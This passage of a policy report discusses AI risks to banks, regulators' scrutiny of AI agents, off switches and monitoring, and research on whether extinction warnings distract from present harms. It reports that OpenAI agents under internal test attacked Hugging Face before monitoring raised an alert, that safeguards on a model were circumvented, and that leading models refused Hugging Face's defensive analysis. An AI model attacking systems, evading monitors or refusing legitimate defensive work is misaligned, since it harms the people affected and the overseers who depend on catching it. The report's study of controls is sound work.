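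On 13 October Reuters, citing six people familiar with the matter, described a wider effort. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were questioning banks of all sizes, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They asked what limits banks placed on AI agents, who monitored and approved the agents' actions, and whether a bank could trace an agent's decisions afterwards. They also asked how banks would stop an agent from exceeding its authority, how they would shut it down, and whether the banks used AI developed in China.

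Those questions resemble the ones researchers ask about loss of control, and they concern the AI agents that the agencies left out of their model risk guidance in April. However, the regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do. The three agencies declined to comment, so the details come from anonymous sources.

British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare-metal recovery, in which a bank rebuilds its systems on clean machines independent of its main technology. This makes it harder for an attacker who has compromised the main system to destroy the backup too. It is expensive, and the authorities planned to work with banks rather than introduce new requirements. Sources also told Reuters that supervisors had asked euro-area banks to map where they and their suppliers used AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart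 them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps.

### Which safeguards serve both purposes?

Some of these measures would help prevent both a financial crisis and loss of control over AI, but often only if both banks and AI developers adopted them.

| Safeguard | How it helps financial stability | How it reduces the risk of losing control of AI | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release controls | Give banks time to fix flaws before attackers get a powerful model | Give evaluators time to find dangerous behaviour before wide use, but miss incidents during development | Both |
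| Agent permissions | Limit the payments, data and systems that a faulty or hijacked agent can reach | Limit an agent's opportunity to act against people's wishes, including during tests | Both |
| Shutdown | Lets a bank stop an agent before its mistakes spread | Lets a developer stop a model or training run, if staff notice the problem and the system can't evade them | Both |
| Incident reporting | Warns other banks and suppliers about an attack | Shows developers and governments how unwanted behaviour begins | Both |
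| Recovery copies | Let a bank restore accounts and payments | Limit the damage afterwards, but do not restrain the AI | Financial stability |
| Supplier mapping | Shows which banks would suffer if one supplier failed | Helps people find where a faulty model is running, but does not make it safer | Mostly financial stability |

Measures inside banks mainly limit an AI agent's opportunity to cause harm, which is one of the conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A bank can require approval before an agent moves money, but it can't change the goals the agent acquired in training or stop the developer from making the next model more capable.

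Incident reporting has a more basic limit, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach three days before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert. A strict reporting deadline for OpenAI would have achieved little in those three days, but a duty to report smaller warning signs might have prompted an earlier investigation.

### Why a bank's off switch does not restrain a developer

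A bank usually rents access to a frontier model, which runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. When the bank shuts down its agent, it stops sending requests to the model, but other customers can still use the model and engineers can continue training its successor. If a bank runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can delete only its own copy.

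The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so even a perfect off switch at every bank would not have stopped them. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover models used inside the companies that build them.

The developer also needs a way to shut down its own AI. Under OpenAI's new procedures, monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the test or training run. This is a much more direct safeguard against loss of control than anything a bank can install, but it depends on the tools detecting the behaviour, and OpenAI could abandon the procedure as easily as it adopted it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make a shutdown capability compulsory.

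However, a developer's ability to switch off a model can create a problem for banks. In June, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the US government restricted exports of both. Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone, including its own employees, for about two weeks. Any bank that depended on one of them to find or repair flaws would have lost it with little warning. A safeguard against dangerous AI could therefore cause the kind of supplier failure financial regulators fear, unless banks know where they use each model and can manage without it.

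### Using frontier AI while slowing it down

Supervisors want banks to use frontier AI to defend themselves. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), sent to the chair of the Treasury Committee in July, Bailey supported using the latest available models where appropriate to find flaws and respond to attacks. Buch also asked for stronger AI-enabled defences, with human oversight. But supporters of pacing want to slow the development of better models.

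A bank can use Mythos to search its software for flaws even while Anthropic delays the next model. The Bank of England's best case requires that frontier AI doesn't rapidly gain further offensive abilities, that existing abilities don't spread quickly to attackers, and that defenders adapt fast enough. Financial supervisors can help defenders adapt faster, but the growth of offensive abilities is largely outside their control. Slowing AI development could limit that growth and give banks more time to repair old systems.

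The harder disagreement is about access to the most powerful models. Bailey told MPs that some restriction was an important part of managing the risk. The ESRB wanted timely access for the EU, because most leading developers are outside the EU and banks without the models could become weak points in a connected system. Both positions are reasonable, because wider access lets more banks find their own flaws but also gives criminals seeking the models more accounts to steal and more insiders to bribe.

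Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by sharing the results more widely. JPMorgan, the only bank among the named launch partners, can now pass what it learns to smaller banks, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Smaller banks with the same flaws can then get some of the model's benefit without having access to it. Anthropic also plans to extend access to British financial institutions, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*.

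Safeguards within models can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, leading US models refused to help because its requests too closely resembled preparations for an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Anthropic has responded by offering fewer restrictions to security professionals who verify their identity. This seems better than removing the restrictions for everyone, but a company has to be approved before an emergency.

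Open-weight models also limit how much pacing can help banks. The Bank of England cites evidence that these models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models, and that their safeguards are often easy to remove. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while open-weight developers did not, the gap would shrink and defenders would lose part of their head start. A slowdown that also covered open-weight developers would give banks more time.

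## Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics object that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already causes. This distraction argument became common in 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction attracted worldwide coverage. People who debate it often mix up three claims:

- Talk of extinction makes people less concerned about present harms.
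- Talk of extinction is a poor way to persuade people to act.
- Talk of extinction changes what editors, funders and officials work on, whatever the public thinks.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, warnings that persuade hardly anyone are unlikely to make the public forget about job losses, but they could still take up an official's time.

### The critics' case

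*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also said this portrayal lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the journal that the industry's letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

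Other academics also complained about whose views were getting attention. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that many experts had warned about AI's present risks for years before Geoffrey Hinton spoke up. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender objected that too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics, which makes it a poor basis for policy.

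*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned the urgency on the grounds that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were already under way and extinction from AI was not. It argued that if company leaders really thought their current or next models might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This was a fair challenge in 2023, but by 2026 some company staff thought the danger was only years away, and many of them had asked for a way to slow down.

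Critics also say that talk of extinction helps companies by shifting scrutiny to the future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that companies use such talk to look responsible while escaping pressure over harms they are causing now. Even an executive who sincerely fears superintelligence may prefer questions about future risks to questions about a chatbot that has already harmed a customer.

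El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, added that people might come to accept present harms as the price of avoiding a future catastrophe. He relied partly on the claim that humans still made every important advance in AI, and progress since then has weakened that claim. But his point about accepting present harms doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

### Are the premises true?

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics had mostly made the argument in newspapers, interviews and blog posts, so they set it out formally:

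1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
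3. Therefore, discussion of existential risk distracts people from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this growth better than talk of extinction does. ChatGPT excited investors and also made more people worry about extinction. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but executives have dominated such debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks of their products.

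Swoboda and colleagues also see limited evidence that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images, for instance, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company withdrew the feature. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Some of these replies are weaker than others. Tobacco companies played down harm their products were already causing, and critics accuse AI companies of doing the same while talking about future harm. Google's response to the Gemini images shows only that a company will deal with a present problem once it becomes a public embarrassment. The formal version is also harder to defend than necessary, because it includes four claimed effects when one might be enough to cause some distraction.

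On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention isn't always zero-sum. Regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk, and fear of a large risk can strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They concede that some distraction is possible, especially if companies talked only about systems that don't exist yet and dismissed current harms. There are also trade-offs, since removing biased or toxic material from training data may help people today but do little to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, has a stake in the answer, but the concessions make the paper more credible.

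### Should people ignore an unlikely disaster?

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, had a different objection to the *Nature* editorial. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

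Price thinks people should demand a much lower risk when all of humanity is at stake. As a very crude upper limit, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million flights. Joe Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is 500,000 times as high, although it covers decades rather than a single flight.

Price also argues that people who dismiss the danger need a much stronger case than people who take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it could contribute to a far worse outcome than wrongly taking it seriously. He accuses *Nature* of dismissing the concerns of leading scientists without comparable expertise on the other side.

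An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people have to rely on experts to filter such claims, and that the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny. This is a good answer as long as many experts remain worried, but it makes his case depend on their judgement.

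Price gives a convincing reason not to ignore extinction, but his principle doesn't establish how much attention extinction should get. A critic could accept the principle and still think newspapers devote too much space to extinction and too little to biased lending. Price wants people to work on both, partly because decisions about AI today may limit later choices. Whether people can worry about both is an empirical question.

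### Experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

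Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. All the passages came from real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then rated harms on up to three measures: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The February study used only the first measure. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing likelihood with impact in their answers, so they asked about the two separately in May and used all three measures in June.

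The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. A dash means they gave no result for that measure.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
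| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They don't appear to have consistently reduced concern about immediate harms, as they would have if they had distracted people. Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings for immediate harm are positive, though most of those six are too uncertain to show that concern rose.

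The exception was in the May study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The larger June study didn't repeat this result. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in May. The studies differed, though, in that half of the May participants were British and each May participant rated one statement of each kind rather than all of them. The May result may well have been due to chance, but the data don't exclude a real effect in Britain.

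In June, participants rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact, although extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. Perhaps many participants were already giving ratings near the top of the scale, or didn't take the existential statements literally.

The design also let participants raise all their ratings at once, and those who read about extinction did so on top of their usual news. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about biased lending. The experiments measured opinions only once, soon after a few minutes of reading, so they can't show what months of coverage would do. And the participants were members of the public, not the officials, funders and editors whose attention the critics worry about.

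Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that welcomed the study, went further and treated it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The evidence supports that conclusion only for the immediate effect on public opinion.

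A smaller experiment also found no sign of distraction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether human-like descriptions of AI change people's views. But they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of article excerpts about catastrophic risks and other major harms, and questioned them before and after.

The readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. Hou and colleagues found a Bayes factor of about seven for this last result, meaning the data fit "no change" about seven times better than "change". This tests distraction only indirectly, because the readers were asked whether AI would match or replace people such as doctors and teachers, not how much job losses worried them.

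A packet full of warnings didn't clearly make people more afraid that humans would lose control of AI, which suggests the warnings may not be very persuasive.

### Do warnings of extinction persuade people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues fear extinction from AI but think it is the wrong subject for a public campaign. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. It recommends talking about jobs and children instead, to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

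Trippenbach and colleagues tested this advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. They typically saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

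Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risks, and their colleagues work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They had an interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail. A bigger problem is that three messages are a small sample of what people might say on a theme. One badly received message, about AI as a therapist, lowered the average for mental health. Respondents also chose between sentences on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed a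 petition or contacted a politician.

A message can also outperform others without changing many minds. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts in which AI transformed the economy as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people cared about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

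The message test also took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, suggests that a real incident can make warnings of catastrophe more believable. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

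In the first round, participants were told to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men in the script with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified and no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

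The script began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to the attack and possible catastrophes. Engagious had expected people to take the larger risks more seriously once it had acknowledged their existing worries. If that is right, talking about present harms can help people who want to warn about extinction. But these were small group discussions, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the tests can't isolate the effect of the incident.

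Participants in the first round supported six proposed safeguards, including incident reports and kill switches, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that the public doesn't have to fear extinction to accept strict rules. It also makes the message test less discouraging for safety campaigners, because people who respond poorly to warnings of extinction may still support the safeguards.

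### What the public worries about

Polls find that Americans worry more about present harms than about extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in March 2026, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. A YouGov poll of 20,810 adults in April 2023 found that 46% were concerned about AI doing so, but the two questions are too different to show a decline.

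Job loss was the main worry among nearly 52,000 people in a survey that YouGov carried out for Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 42% of US voters thought AI mostly hurt the national economy, while 27% thought it helped. We can learn little from these results about attention to bank runs or herding, which are probably too technical for most voters to mention.

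Concern about jobs has mostly risen during years of warnings about extinction, which suggests that the warnings have not crowded out other fears. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities increased from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found increases in every age group between 2024 and 2026, the largest being among adults under 30 (from 61% to 73%).

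Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Warnings of extinction became prominent in 2023, but so did ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the timing alone what caused the increase.

One trend fits the distraction argument better. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction from AI had risen since March 2025, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. But people had also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and slightly more were very concerned about particular harms. Such trends don't show how much of the change came from warnings rather than from layoffs, new products or personal experience.

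Fear of extinction may also have little influence on which issues people consider important. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not list AI in their top two.

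This makes it hard to believe that fear of extinction has taken over voters' attention. But it is not entirely reassuring for people who work on present harms, because the 6% includes everyone who prioritized AI for any reason.

Experts' concerns are also spread across several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of AI risk concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose centralisation of power, and 22.1% chose disinformation. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice was only about twice as popular as expected by chance.

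### Editors, funders and officials

Talk of extinction could still take up institutions' time even if the public rarely thinks about it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters pay little attention to an issue, policy depends mostly on elites and institutions. A few well-known scientists and executives might then influence what ministers discuss without changing public opinion.

In 2023, Grunewald looked for signs that people working on present harms had lost attention or money after extinction became a major topic that spring. He examined new policies, Google searches, social media followers and grants, and compared the dispute with environmentalism, where people work on both climate change and local pollution. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his review.

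Grunewald found little sign that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. Google searches for AI ethics and for many of its leading advocates had held steady or grown, and several of those advocates were gaining followers faster than before. Large foundations were still funding organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Searches about copyright were a possible exception, since his statistical model linked more interest in extinction to less interest in copyright.

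The reviewer considered each kind of evidence weak by itself, and he worked in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. The review also covered only the first months after the warnings became prominent. Foundations often plan their grants long in advance, so any effect on funding might have appeared later. Even where an organisation's income grew, it might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

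The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023 is the clearest example of talk of extinction taking up institutions' time, since it gave catastrophic risks much more room than present harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that international meetings should deal with global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss. Their argument is reasonable for harms that one country can handle alone, such as biased decisions by its own welfare agencies, but less convincing for misinformation and financial instability, which also cross borders.

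## Do the two worries compete for governments' attention?

Concern about existential risk has not visibly pushed financial and other near-term risks off governments' agendas. In 2026 American officials gave more time to both dangerous frontier models and AI risks in banking. At international AI summits, enthusiasm about economic growth has drawn attention away from both kinds of risk. The evidence is limited because most of it shows what governments publish rather than how officials spend their time.

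### How issues reach the agenda

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed the best-known theory of limited agendas, notably in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). A government can deal with thousands of matters at once by leaving each to a specialised agency or committee. But a president, cabinet or full legislature has to take up major decisions more or less one at a time, so a new issue that reaches them tends to delay or displace another.

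As a result, policy often changes little for years and then changes abruptly. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in US federal budgets, where most spending changes slightly from year to year but some of it changes enormously. A dramatic event can trigger an abrupt change. Congress had failed for years to agree on a law covering tanker design, clean-up plans and compensation, but it passed one after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. The spill drew more attention to the whole subject, so those issues didn't have to take attention from one another.

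For the two worries about AI, the theory allows three patterns:

- If they compete, attention to one should fall as attention to the other rises, especially within a single committee or agency.
- If they reinforce each other, attention to both should rise together, especially after a dramatic event.
- If they are independent, a change in one should tell us nothing about the other.

If governments' attention to both worries rises or falls together, that doesn't prove that attention to one affects attention to the other, because something else may have caused both changes. A new government, for example, can lose interest in both at once.

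Percentages can also mislead, because existential risk can take up a larger share of the AI debate without reducing the time spent on other AI issues. Suppose a legislature spends 2 of every 100 hours on AI, with 0.4 hours on existential risk and 1.6 on other AI issues. After a dramatic incident, it spends 4 hours on AI, split equally between the two. Existential risk's share has risen from 20% to 50%, but other AI issues also get more time than before. The extra hours have come from subjects such as health or transport.

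Swedish media coverage doesn't fit well with the idea that the two worries compete. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified articles by whether they emphasised concrete risks in the near future, hypothetical or existential risks, or no risk. It found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, when extinction from AI also became a worldwide story. This is only one country, though, and journalists' priorities may differ from officials'.

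### The AI summits

Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023, and the priorities in their official texts have changed. Britain organised the first, at Bletchley Park, mainly to discuss frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But it also describes bias, privacy and fairness as "critically important".

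At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies made safety commitments, and governments added innovation to the agenda. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how powerful people in AI talk about it, treats that addition as an early sign of a wider change. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

| Summit text | Severe risks from frontier models | Present and near-term harms |
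|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm, whether from misuse or loss of control | Bias, privacy, fairness, deceptive content |
| Paris, 2025 | Praise for the safety work of earlier summits, but no specific danger | Changes to jobs, market concentration, energy use, false information |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Energy demand and the need for new skills, but not bias or discrimination |

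The Paris text, circulated in the Council of the European Union as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), could support the idea that the two worries compete. Catastrophic risk almost disappeared from it, while jobs and market power became more prominent. The New Delhi text, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), fits that idea less well, because several present harms disappeared too. It is mostly about access to AI, economic growth, science and training. None of the three texts mentions financial stability. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, finance came up in New Delhi as an industry that should adopt AI faster.

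The companies' promises also changed. In Seoul they had agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. In New Delhi they promised to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. IAPS points out that the Seoul promises had limited effect anyway, because several companies still hadn't published the safety plans they had pledged to write.

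Summit texts are an imperfect guide to what governments do. The United States rejected the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi one, along with about 90 other countries and organisations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) finds that safety work continued in testing and technical standards even as speeches mentioned it less. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre still convened an international network of similar bodies.

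*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), written before the Paris meeting, recommended keeping advanced AI as the summits' core subject, or at least giving it a separate track, because the G7, the G20 and the United Nations already held broader discussions. This is a sensible way to keep the two worries from competing within one crowded meeting, but it depends on the other forums dealing with the broader issues.

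Many governments have reasons to put development first. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI policies, finds that development is the dominant theme in all of them. The policies cover safety unevenly and in less depth, mostly in terms of near-term harms, and include few of the monitoring systems needed for longer-term risks. Existential risk barely appears in these policies, so it can't have crowded out near-term harms. Officials who want better schools and clinics are also weighing AI's risks against what their countries would lose by doing without it.

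The next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, may give safety somewhat more attention. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists its two priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", which could fit almost any agenda.

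### Can one law cover both?

The EU's AI Act shows that legislators can add rules on frontier models without dropping rules on present harms. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classed AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those after ChatGPT appeared, and kept the credit rules in the final law of 2024.

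The two sets of rules work differently. A company that supplies a credit-scoring system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk, as the Act defines it, must test the model, reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, while national financial supervisors normally enforce the credit rules for banks. Jones and Baumgartner's theory would predict less competition for attention here than in a single office that did both jobs.

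The rules have moved at different speeds, though. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the rules on credit scoring were due. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the credit rules to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Unfinished standards and industry lobbying explain the delay more directly than fear of extinction does, although someone who believes the distraction argument could point to the order of events.

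Three American states have instead passed laws that deal only with frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits from 2028. None of these laws would help someone whose bank used a biased model to reject their loan application.

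The legislators did not ignore such people, though. Illinois had already passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in employment. In 2025, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship, two weeks after he signed SB 53. A narrow law takes up some legislative time, but it can be easier to pass than a broad one that every industry wants to change.

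Even a single-purpose law may matter to banks. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incidents it covers include cyberattacks and thefts that a frontier model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion theft from a bank by an AI agent could therefore meet a definition that people usually associate with mass deaths.

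Both kinds of law can also have the same opponents. The Trump administration supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but Congress rejected it in 2025 (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026). A broad moratorium would have threatened rules on chatbots and employment as well as rules on catastrophic risk, so supporters of each had a reason to oppose it.

### Which risks do American officials name?

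Migineishvili and colleagues read the 18 reports that US state AI committees had published, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. Legislatures and governors set up these committees to study AI and recommend policy. The team tallied which risks each report mentioned and compared the results with a large catalogue of research on AI risks.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research documents |
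|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 0% | 48% |

The committees wrote far more about present harms than about loss of control. Their lists of risks show no sign that talk of extinction distracted them. The comparison with research exaggerates the gap, because the catalogue draws on documents written to list AI risks, while a committee that wanted to use AI in state offices had less reason to be exhaustive.

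The committees also wrote more about benefits than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it discussed each side in nine policy areas. On government services, the reports earned 83% of the possible points for discussing benefits and 58% for discussing risks. On agriculture, they mentioned no risks at all. Companies had a large role in some of the discussions, and 19 of the 35 outside participants who advised New Jersey's committee came from industry. Finance wasn't one of the nine areas, and neither bank runs nor runaway AI seems to have been a major subject.

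The reports were a poor guide to later laws, though. California's and Illinois's committees didn't mention AI pursuing its own goals, yet both states went on to regulate frontier models. The legislators may have changed their minds soon after the reports, or they may have got their ideas from other people.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) measures how often, and in how much detail, federal AI policy documents from January 2020 to January 2026 mention 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. Finance and insurance received comparatively little attention, as did healthcare and social assistance, although experts rated both sectors as highly vulnerable. Most documents that mentioned a sector or risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

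Banks already have to follow many general rules on risk, security and fair lending, so this result may not mean that officials neglected AI in finance. The study counts only documents about AI, so it would miss cases where an examiner applied those rules to a bank's AI model. It also ends before the events that led financial authorities to address frontier AI.

### What has Washington done since March 2026?

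In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. They dealt mainly with children's safety, creators' rights, free speech, jobs, energy costs and overriding state laws that the administration thought too burdensome. The White House opposed creating a new AI regulator and wanted existing agencies to handle AI in their own industries. It mentioned severe risks only briefly, saying that national-security agencies should be able to assess them.

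The Mythos model changed what officials were discussing within a few weeks. By October, the administration had restricted exports of two frontier models and signed its voluntary safety accord. Members of Congress had proposed tests and off switches, and financial officials had questioned banks about their AI agents.

Attention to dangerous models and to AI risks in banking therefore rose together, largely because of the same models and incidents. Jones and Baumgartner's theory would predict this when a dramatic event enlarges a subject. The shared rise doesn't show that one worry caused the other, since the administration could have acted on cyberattacks without considering extinction.

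Biased lending did not get the same increase in attention. In April 2025 President Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. This weakened one of the main legal tools against biased credit models. But he did this almost a year before Mythos, and the reason was his administration's opposition to disparate-impact law, not concern about existential risk.

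### The Federal Reserve's survey

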